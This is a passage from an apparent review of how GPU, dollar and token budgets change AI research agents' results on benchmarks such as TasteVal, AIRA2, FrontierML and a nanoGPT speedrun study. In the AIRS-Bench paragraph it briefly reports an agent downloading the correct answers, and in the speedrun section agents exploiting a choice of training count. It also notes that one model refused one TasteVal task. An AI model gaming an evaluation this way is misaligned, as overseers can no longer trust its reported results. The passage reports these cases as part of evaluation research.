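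One successful prototype run can weaken a negative conclusion more than several failed ones can strengthen it. If the run used the same set-up as the final runs and did not exploit a loophole, the evaluators can no longer say that the agent is unable to do the task, only that it often fails. On *ResearchGym*, an agent built on GPT-5 beat the baselines in only one of 15 runs, yet in a single run it surpassed the solution from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for special attention. An agent that succeeds in one run out of 15 has an 87% chance of failing both of two final runs. If its only success came in a prototype run that the evaluators left out, readers would underestimate what it can do.

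A late breakthrough in a prototype matters most for questions about compute. If one prototype broke through at hour 35 and the final runs ended without success at hour 30, their failure is weak evidence about what 40 hours would bring.

### The extra runs in InnovationEval

In InnovationEval, neither agent came close to matching SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours. Even the two main runs don't meet the conditions for pooling, because one used Fable 5 and the other used Sol. With a uniform prior, Fable 5's single failure puts an upper bound of 78% on its success rate. Counting Sol's failure at half weight lowers the bound to 70%, and counting it fully lowers it to 63%.

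The same conditions apply to Owen and Bye's follow-up runs with agents that already knew SDPO, although those runs are not prototypes. None can count as an ordinary repeat of the original test, because each used a different model or prompt.

Prototyping runs can still be informative, because the differences should have made the task easier. If Fable 5 is at least as likely to succeed with the paper as without it, one failure in each condition limits its success rate without the paper to 78%, compared with 95% for the original failure alone. Neither limit uses a prior. The assumption is uncertain because the task requires a new technique.

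Runs from when Epoch AI was prototyping the task would need the same checks. Six failures by Fable 5 on the final version of the task, with the full 3,000 GPU-hours, would greatly strengthen the case that Fable 5 rarely succeeds. Failures by an older model would add little because, according to Owen and Bye, recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. One genuine success by Fable 5 would change the conclusion more than any of these failures.

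### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can decide for themselves how much the prototypes should count if the evaluators publish:

- the number of prototypes they made, including those that crashed or that they stopped early;
- the model version, prompt, tools, budget and scoring method for each one;
- each prototype's score, when it reached that score, and why the run ended;
- every change to the task, with the result that prompted it;
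- the date on which they froze the task, and how they decided to do so;
- any rule for including or weighting prototypes, and whether they chose it before the final runs;
- the conclusion with the prototypes ignored, at partial weight and at full weight.

For the invented agent, a short version might read: "We made nine prototypes and excluded three because they used an older model. The other six used the final prompt and budget. All six failed, as did both final runs. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 63% without the prototypes, 39% with them at half weight and 28% with them at full weight."

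## Experiments that compare smaller and larger budgets

In 2024, the benchmark RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. The agents scored higher than the experts when both had two hours, and lower when both had eight. This suggested that agents gain less from extra time than people do. Newer experiments use much larger budgets, and in most of them the best agents keep improving.

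Evaluators can compare budgets by starting separate runs with different limits, or by making one long run and recording the score it had reached at earlier points. The second method uses less compute, but it can understate what an agent would achieve with a smaller budget, because the agent plans for the longer run. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) could use separate runs because its time limits were short. Ten open-source language models each worked on four data-science competitions for 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, five times at each limit. Those 600 runs take at most 113 hours in total. At 40 GPU-hours each, 600 runs would take 24,000 GPU-hours, so researchers who study longer runs often take the scores for smaller budgets from earlier points in a long run.

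### How TasteVal measures compute efficiency

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. The eight tasks are unpublished and cover work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. Each model made six runs per task, and each run had a budget of 40 hours on one H100. Time the agent spent thinking while the GPU was idle didn't count towards the budget, but total time was limited to 120 hours. Only 1.3% of the model runs reached that limit. The system kept agents working until the budget ran out, so they couldn't stop early, as many did on AutoLab.

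The model under test describes an experiment but never writes code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports back. The 24 human experts had the same budgets and coding agent, and at least two of them attempted each task. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needs to reach a score divided by the compute the model needs. Two runs rarely end on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. In an invented example, the expert ends at 70% accuracy after 40 hours, and the model passes 70% at hour 20. The model's multiplier is $40/20 = 2$, however much it improves afterwards. On another task, the model ends at 66% after 40 hours, a score the expert passed at hour 10, so its multiplier is $10/40 = 0.25$.

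The overall figure is the geometric mean of the two efficiency ratios, $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25} = 0.71$. An ordinary average would be 1.125, which would put the model ahead even though it was twice as efficient on one task and only a quarter as efficient on the other.

This method can't distinguish well between models that are far better or far worse than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0, whichever is closest to it in release date, and then convert the result into expert units.

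Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older o1 model had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of its budget, or less than three hours, to match its final score. The multiplier applies to serial compute, since each run had one GPU and ran one experiment at a time. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 needs half the time on the same hardware, but might not get the same result in the same time on half the hardware.

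### Why differences between tasks dominate the interval

The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide even though the model made 42 runs (it refused one of the eight tasks). Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval with a two-level bootstrap over tasks and runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

Suppose a model has a multiplier of 2 on six tasks. If its multiplier on a seventh is 20, the geometric mean is 2.8, and if it is 0.2, the mean is 1.4. One unusual task can therefore change the overall result by a factor of two. Repeating runs on the same seven tasks doesn't show how common such tasks are.

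The published interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.34 in the natural logarithm of the multiplier. If repeated runs on a task typically differed from their average by a factor of two, variation between runs would contribute only $\ln 2/\sqrt{42}$, or about 0.11, to that standard error. Because standard errors combine as squares, even an unlimited number of runs on the same tasks would narrow the interval by only about 5% on a log scale, while four times as many tasks would halve it.

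The interval also leaves out uncertainty in the human baseline, because the bootstrap treats the experts' results as fixed. Each task had an average of three experts, so a different group might have set a quite different baseline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets their average run against the best human attempt, which probably benefited from some luck.

### What the later hours added

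Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 compares the model with people, so it doesn't mean that more compute would help the model. A model could have a high multiplier because it improves quickly and then stops improving.

TasteVal also measures final scores, on a scale where a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. At 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, it would match their final score after about 17 hours, and the remaining 23 hours would add only about 14% to that gain. This is rough because the two averages don't combine exactly, but it suggests that scores rose fairly little in the second half of the run.

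When the curve is flat, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. Suppose a model reaches 0.98 at hour 10, 1.00 at hour 20 and 1.02 at hour 40. If the expert finishes at 1.00, the model's multiplier is 2. If the expert had been slightly less lucky and finished at 0.98, the multiplier would be 4, and if the expert had finished at 1.02, it would be 1.

This may help explain why the two measures have grown at such different rates. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their final scores doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. The slower figure, not the faster one, measures growth in what agents can achieve with a fixed budget.

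Jaffe and Sherburn tested only the 40-hour budget, but they also recalculated the results as if every run had ended earlier. For every cutoff of 10 hours or more, Opus 5.5's multiplier was between 2.0 and 2.4. The best model kept its lead over the experts as time increased, whereas in RE-Bench the experts overtook the agents. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear evidence that the experts would overtake the models with a larger GPU budget, although human results varied a lot.

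Newer models make better use of the final hours. After 30 GPU-hours, 21% of GPT-5 runs (about 10 of 48) improved the test score of their chosen solution, compared with 43% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (about 18 of 42). With blind search, 25% of runs would find a new best in the last quarter, so GPT-5 did about as well as chance and Fable 5.1 did clearly better. The difference between the two models would be about 2.3 standard errors if the runs were independent, but runs on the same task tend to be similar, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The percentages also don't show how large the late improvements were.

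Once older models such as o1 had a working solution, they often used the rest of their budget to adjust its settings. With more GPU-hours, they would probably have made more adjustments. The newest models combined and modified known methods more often. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. No human submission contained one either, so the tasks may not require one.

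In the best human runs, the researchers also handled noise better. They measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and ignored any later gain smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it may have used some of its GPU-hours to build on results that were due to chance.

TasteVal gives agents a quick and fairly reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation data on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts had been able to see the score while they worked, so the lower figures understate how well the models would do against people under equal conditions.

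### More thinking with the same GPU budget

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied inference compute while keeping the GPU budget at 40 hours. They ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before acting. The model's multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. On these estimates, going from low to maximum effort helped about as much as multiplying the GPU time by 2.2.

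They then tested a version called Super-Think, which made the model think even more by not letting it sit idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, the model was 1.38 times as compute-efficient in this version as at maximum effort, and it cost 53% more. The 95% interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

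The transcripts suggest that Super-Think could help by spending less GPU time on unpromising experiments. It often predicted an experiment's numerical result beforehand and wrote down when it would abandon the experiment. It cancelled an average of 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 for the ordinary version. Stopping a hopeless job after one hour instead of five leaves four more GPU-hours for the next idea.

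An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including GPU time at $2.50 an hour. Forty GPU-hours come to $100, so the language models (the coding agent and the monitors as well as the model under test) cost more than the experiments, whereas in the Athanor campaign the experiments cost more. An expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary, about as much as 32 Opus 5.5 runs.

METR (2026) has proposed a measure for comparisons of this kind, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four TasteVal tasks. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost on all four, so the expenditure horizon, if it exists, lies beyond the tested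 budgets.

### From one GPU to a forecast

If better research taste makes each GPU-hour more productive, AI companies could speed up their research without buying more GPUs. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, includes this effect. It can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last.

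The model needs an estimate of how quickly taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, had assumed in August 2026 that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted this figure and left everything else unchanged:

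| Forecast | Kokotajlo's figure | TasteVal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste in frontier research improves as fast as taste on tasks that fit on one GPU. It also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast.

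Even if all of that holds, the measurement is too imprecise to rule out Kokotajlo's figure of 8 points per doubling, because the 95% interval for the TasteVal figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8. The table is therefore better evidence of how strongly the forecast depends on the number of points per doubling than of what that number is.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added their estimate to Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could sustain its own algorithmic progress. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

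### One, four and eight GPUs in AIRA2

TasteVal agents had one GPU each. Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the number of GPUs as well as the hours. Earlier research agents had stopped improving within 24 hours, and previous studies had identified three likely causes:

- an agent with one GPU waits for each experiment and tests too few ideas;
- noisy or faulty validation scores lead the search towards solutions that only look good;
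- fixed prompts for steps such as "debug" or "improve" give the agent one attempt at each step, with no chance to investigate.

AIRA2's parallel workers, each with its own GPU, reduce waiting, and its hidden evaluation data makes the scores more reliable. Each worker can run code, read the errors and try again before it submits anything, instead of following fixed prompts. A central program keeps a population of solutions and gives each free worker one to improve or two to combine, favouring those with higher scores.

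Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, with three 72-hour runs per competition. Scores are percentile ranks among the human entries, from 0 for last place to 100 for first. They did separate runs for each GPU count, but took the 3-hour and 24-hour scores from the 72-hour runs. Most of the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points.

| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
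|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, every attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, no hidden evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 GPUs, newer language model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

More hours helped at every GPU count. One GPU gained 6.7 points between hours 24 and 72, and eight GPUs gained 4.2.

Going from one GPU to four raised AIRA2's score after 24 hours by 14.4 points, while going from four to eight raised it by only 0.6. After 72 hours, four GPUs scored slightly higher than eight, despite using half as many GPU-hours. That difference is well within the noise, but someone who had tested only four GPUs against eight could easily have concluded that AIRA2 doesn't benefit from more compute.

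Extra GPUs also helped little when the workers couldn't build on each other's results. When every attempt started from scratch, the score with eight GPUs rose only 1.2 points between hours 24 and 72, and ended less than two points above the score with a single GPU whose worker improved on earlier solutions.

Hidden evaluation mattered as much as the number of GPUs. After 24 hours, eight GPUs without hidden evaluation and one GPU with it both scored 56.8. By 72 hours, the single GPU was more than seven points ahead. Without hidden evaluation, agents measured their own solutions on data splits that could change between attempts. Evaluators who looked only at the results for eight GPUs without hidden evaluation would see a plateau and might blame the task or the model.

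Extra compute also partly made up for a weaker agent design. AIRA2 with fixed, single-attempt prompts was 5.5 points behind the full version after 3 hours, but 2.3 points behind after 72 hours. An agent that can't investigate a bug may still get past it if it has time to start over enough times.

AIRA2 scored 59.9 with eight GPUs after three hours and 56.8 with one GPU after 24 hours, although each used 24 GPU-hours. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. This seems to contradict the argument that, for the same number of GPU-hours, an agent on one GPU should do at least as well as one with several. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the single worker tended to get stuck refining similar solutions, while eight workers built up a more varied population of solutions. In principle, one GPU could explore the same variety, one solution at a time, but AIRA2's search doesn't do this on its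 own. The results of an agent designed for many GPUs may therefore be a poor guide to what one GPU can achieve.

### Dividing a budget between GPUs and hours

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores for $N$ GPUs and $t$ hours:

$$P(N,t) = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \log_{10}(\gamma t + 1)\,\log_{10}(\beta N + 1)$$

with $\alpha = 0.973$, $\gamma = 2.631$ and $\beta = 4.854$. More hours help less once there are many, and so do more GPUs. For a budget of $C$ GPU-hours, the formula gives the highest score when the number of GPUs is about

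$$N^* = \sqrt{\gamma C/\beta}$$

With 24 GPU-hours, the best choice is four GPUs for six hours, which has a predicted score of 61. The predicted score is 57 for one GPU for 24 hours and 60 for eight GPUs for three hours. With 192 GPU-hours, the best choice is about ten GPUs for 19 hours. Each time the budget doubles, the best number of GPUs and the best number of hours both increase by a factor of about 1.4.

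The formula fits the data closely overall, but it assumes that more GPUs always help. After 72 hours, it predicts a score of 78 for eight GPUs, which scored 76.0, and 74 for four, which scored 76.5. The formula is therefore weak evidence about how well 16 or 32 GPUs would score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also stress that the advantage of parallel work is specific to their design.

How much the extra time seems to help depends on the score used. With the newer language model, Gemini 3.1, the percentile rank rose by only 1.6 points between hours 24 and 72, while the share of runs that won a gold medal rose from 41% to 52%. Moving from the top 5% of entries to the top 1% adds only four percentile points, even though it may be the hardest part of the competition.

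In a competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, AIRA2 needed to spend its extra compute on a larger job. The agent first trained its model to predict a second quantity as well, and the score fell. It then noticed that training had stopped after 15 minutes, though up to nine hours were allowed, and that the model was still improving. Training a larger model for longer won a bronze medal, and later refinements won gold. If the agent had spent the extra compute on more short jobs, it would probably have rejected the idea of predicting a second quantity.

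Kaggle tasks are imperfect evidence about research because many winning solutions are public, so a longer search may help partly by giving the agent more chances to recall one. Agents can also score well without solving the task. On AIRS-Bench, a separate set of 20 machine-learning tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11, but a manual check found problems with five of those results. In one case, the agent had downloaded the correct answers.

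### FrontierML: budgets in dollars

In October 2026, the company Induction Labs published FrontierML, a test in which agents get money instead of a fixed number of GPUs. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 481*, an agent has 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for each of 21 tasks, in areas such as language-model training, vision and computer use. The agent decides how much to spend on training compute and data. Induction Labs tested the three budgets separately, so the agents could plan for the amount they had.

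According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with the smallest budget, 52.4 with the middle one and 58.8 with the largest. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 with $10 and 29.6 with $200.

Opus 5.5 gained about 3.0 points per doubling of its budget between $10 and $50, and 3.2 between $50 and $200. It showed no sign of a plateau, so a budget above $200 might have raised its score further. Kimi gained only about 0.9 points per doubling and fell further behind as the budgets grew. Opus 5.5 also scored far higher with $10 than Kimi did with $200. Lack of money was therefore probably not the main reason for Kimi's lower score.

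EconoTimes doesn't report error bars or the number of runs. If the gain from the larger budget varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error over 21 tasks would be 3.3 points. Opus 5.5's total gain of 13.4 points would still be clear, but Kimi's gain of 4.1 points could be chance.

The wallets also cover more than GPU time. At the $2.50 per H100-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used, $10 buys 4 GPU-hours and $200 buys 80. One H100 running for the full 12 hours costs $30. To spend $200 in that time, an agent has to rent several GPUs at once, rent more expensive ones, or buy data or output from other language models. FrontierML therefore can't show whether extra GPU time alone caused the gains.

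Some agents avoided most of the training. In a screenshot-generation task, the best solution fine-tuned an image-generation model, but other high-scoring solutions had a language model write a drawing program. Across all tasks, agents trained new components or whole new models in 28% of runs. An agent that can choose a method that requires little training may need less compute than evaluators expect and benefit less from extra compute.

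### Token budgets are a different question

Some of the clearest evidence that larger budgets help is about inference compute alone. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports how agents' success on cybersecurity, software, mathematics and healthcare tasks changes with the number of tokens they are allowed to use. These agents don't train models, so the results don't show what extra GPU-hours for experiments would do.

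Agents solved around 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. In a longer test that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Budgets also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On the cybersecurity tasks, the best recent models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The estimates for smaller budgets also come from longer runs, in which AISI counted only the successes that came within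 the smaller limit.

A token limit tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in line with the time a person would take, across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions. Research projects that take people weeks could therefore require billions of tokens, and an agent with plenty of GPU-hours might still fail by running out of tokens.

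On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code, and may help less when feedback is slow or noisy. A research agent often waits hours for a training job, and the score it gets back is noisy. More tokens can help it choose jobs and interpret their results, as the TasteVal experiment suggests, but testing an idea still takes GPU time.

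## Studies that repeat the same run many times

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs on a single research task by agents built on 18 different models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs, which have more memory than H100s, and the longest lasted more than eight days. One day of a run takes 192 GPU-hours, almost five times the budget of an entire TasteVal run. The study is unusually useful for seeing how much agents improve after the first day and how much two runs by the same model differ.

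### The optimizer speedrun

The task is a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps (updates to the model's parameters) instead of time. The agent starts with a script that trains a 124-million-parameter language model and has to get the model to a validation loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The starting script needs 3,290 steps, compared with a claimed 2,600 for the best human entry. The agents had no internet access, so they had only their existing knowledge and their own experiments to work from. Most of the gains come from changes to the optimizer.

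Because the score counts steps, faster or more numerous GPUs can't improve it directly. They only let the agent run more experiments.

To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times, on seeds it can't change, and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose this threshold so that a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. It fixed the number of trainings because agents in earlier runs had exploited being able to choose it.

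The margin also reveals how noisy one training job is. On a bell curve, one-in-a-thousand luck lies 3.09 standard deviations from the average. The average of eight jobs therefore has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{3.28 - 3.27859}{3.09} = \frac{0.00141}{3.09} \approx 0.00046$$

and a single job has one of $0.00046 \times \sqrt{8}$, or about 0.0013. If an agent compares two recipes by running each once on different seeds, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.0018. A real improvement of 0.001 would be lost in that noise. Even with eight jobs per recipe, it would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

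The choice of rule also affects the scores. The public leaderboard accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule the same recipe needs 3,290.

### After the first day

The table shows the best run for some of the models. The last column is the number of steps saved after the first 24 hours divided by the number of times the running time doubled.

| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Final steps | Days of agent time | Steps saved per doubling |
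|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 81 |
| Kimi K3 (better of two set-ups) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 102 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | – |

Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after one day and 82% by the end, so half of its progress came after many evaluations would have stopped. Opus 5 saved another 125 steps in less than two extra days.

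GPT-5.5's score did not change after the 24-hour mark, but its run ended only two or three hours later, so the unchanged score is almost no evidence about what more time would have done. Muse Spark 1.1 is a better example of a plateau, since it ran for another 2.7 days and saved only eight steps.

For most entries, Prime Intellect started three or more runs and, after the first day, continued only the most promising one. Fable 5's later gain is real for the run that made it, because each record had to pass the eight-seed test, but nobody knows how much its other runs would have gained. The chosen run may have had an unusually good idea left to develop, in which case the table overstates the value of extra time. It may also have had less room to improve than the runs trailing it, since lagging runs in the AutoLab data tended to catch up. Choosing runs this way also meant that models with a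 poor first day often got less extra time.

The first-day scores also overstate how well a typical run does. Two runs with the same model and software differ by about 54 steps at 24 hours. If that is the average gap and the results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation between runs is about 48 steps, and the best of three runs is on average 41 steps better than a typical one. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35 steps on the first day, less than the usual gap between two runs of the same model. It led GPT-5.5 by 224 steps, which is far too large a gap to be explained by chance variation between runs.

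When Prime Intellect compared runs after 100 experiments instead of after 24 hours, the typical gap between them fell from 54 steps to 43. Some of the variation may come from how quickly an agent runs experiments, although the 100-experiment and 24-hour marks can fall at different stages of a run.

### How the better agents found late gains

Nearly all the models tried similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed mostly in how they ran experiments and read the results.

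Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the training noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also discovered that the same recipe gives slightly different losses even on the same seed. This remaining noise was much smaller than the noise between seeds, so an agent could detect small improvements cheaply by comparing recipes on a shared seed. (In Summers and Dinneen's image-classifier experiments, by contrast, fixing the seed removed little of the noise.)

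For example, Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients for part of its optimizer that looked far better in a simulation. In training, the loss was 0.0021 higher than with the old coefficients. If each set was run once, on different seeds, that difference would be only 1.2 standard errors, which is no reason to reject the change, but if the two runs shared a seed, it could be a clear result.

Stronger agents tested borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when a record seemed likely. Weaker agents often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization method because of its own scaling bugs.

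The stronger agents also went back to old results. A change that does nothing under one recipe may help under another, so a failed experiment rules out less than it seems to. Opus 5 returned to the β2 setting after changing its recipe and set a new record. Kimi K3 removed two parts of a record-setting recipe because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. One of its late retests saved 31 steps, more than a tenth of its total gain after the first day.

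These habits explain how extra GPU time can keep improving results even when an agent has run out of obviously new ideas, and why it may not. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight nanoGPT speedrun runs. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements beat the best result so far, yet agents built on 91% of them. An agent that works this way can use most of a larger compute budget refining results that scored well by chance.

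Changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory, mattered less. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the same speedrun with two harnesses each, and any effect on the final records was small compared with the noise. Kimi K3 finished at 2,930 steps with one harness and 2,974 with the other, a gap that two runs with the same harness could easily produce. The harness did change how the agents worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many small side experiments per training job with the Prime Agent harness as with Claude Code, without a clear benefit to its record.

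### Engineering gains repeat more reliably than insights

A speedrun has one score and one starting script, so its results may not carry over to other research. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, from detecting dead trees to predicting the properties of molecules. Its test, Agent4Sci, gives an agent eight H200s for 12 hours (96 GPU-hours) to improve on the best published model. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by an average of 10.4%.

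Zhong and colleagues then ran Opus 4.6 three more times on six of the benchmarks. They also did a restricted run on each, where the agent could tune existing settings but not change the method. The table gives the percentage improvement over the published model.

| Benchmark | Four full runs | Average | Standard deviation | Settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
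| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 | 19.6 | 4.6 |

Gains from ordinary engineering varied very little between runs, even when they were large. On Mars-Bench, most of the improvement came from replacing part of the published model with a stronger, well-known one, and the agent did this in every run.

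PFDelta required a less obvious idea, which was to reformulate the training objective using the benchmark's own error measure. The agent found this idea in two of four runs, and those runs improved the score about twice as much as the others. The exact 95% confidence interval for its chance of finding the idea is 7% to 93%. Only one of the six benchmarks depended on an insight like this, so the contrast between insight and engineering is plausible but hardly established.

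One lucky run can also change a ranking. The main results include the PFDelta run that scored 64.4%. Replacing it with the four-run average would lower Opus 4.6's overall figure from 10.4% to 9.6%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues don't treat the averages as a leaderboard.

They also made four three-day runs, two with Opus 4.6 and two with OpenAI's Codex, to test the effect of running six times as long. All four had extra instructions encouraging the agents to review the literature and try bolder ideas. On a harder version of PFDelta, Opus did its most productive work in the first 12 hours and spent the remaining 60 adjusting learning rates. Codex made its breakthrough only after the first day, when it used a neural network to supply a good starting point for a conventional equation solver. This cut the error by 99.5%, but each prediction took about 16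 times as long as with Opus's solution.

The other benchmark, CarbonGlobe, tests forecasts of carbon in ecosystems. Opus had cut the error by 35% in an earlier 12-hour run with the same extra instructions. In three days it cut the error by only 8.8%, because it never found the design that had worked before. Codex made no progress for nearly 40 hours, then combined dozens of models into one ensemble. This reduced its validation error by 37% but raised its test error by 25%.

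Zhong and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs "do not scale with time alone", but their four runs support only a weaker claim. In three of them, most of the extra time helped little, but in the fourth it led to a discovery that a 12-hour run would have missed. One late breakthrough in four runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 81%. The CarbonGlobe result is better evidence that a fresh start can help more than a longer run.

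### When most runs fail

The agent beat the strongest method in a paper's starting code in one of 15 *ResearchGym* runs, which gives a simple 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for its chance of doing so. The calculation treats all 15 runs as equally likely to succeed, although they cover five quite different tasks with three runs each.

The scores varied so much mainly because many runs barely worked. On a task about splitting scientific text into tokens, the agent averaged 14.0 with a standard deviation of 24.2. The best of its three runs scored 41.9, about three times the average, so the other two must have scored zero. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the average accuracy was 31% and the best was 80%, below the 87% that the starting code achieved. Variation of this kind mostly reflects whether the agent can get an experiment to finish and produce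 a valid score, and is weak evidence of whether its research ideas are good.

*ResearchGym* also tested whether more time would help by resuming the best run on each task for another 12 hours, with another $10 for the language model, and found no improvement. Because these were again the best runs rather than typical ones, the failed runs might have gained more from an extension.

A tool for launching several training jobs at once made results worse. The agent averaged 0.13 with the tool and 0.39 in ordinary runs, on a scale where 1 matches the published solution. The agent had the tool in only one run per task, and the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, given how much ordinary runs varied. The transcripts are more convincing evidence than the averages that the tool hurt results. In one run, the agent launched three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed the jobs had failed,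 and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

All the runs used a single GPU, so the experiment tested parallel work, not additional hardware. But an agent that can't keep track of three jobs on one GPU is unlikely to benefit much from three GPUs. AIRA2's central program avoids this problem.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a team of nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on an open problem in AI alignment (research on making AI systems behave as people intend). The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training data. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

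$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

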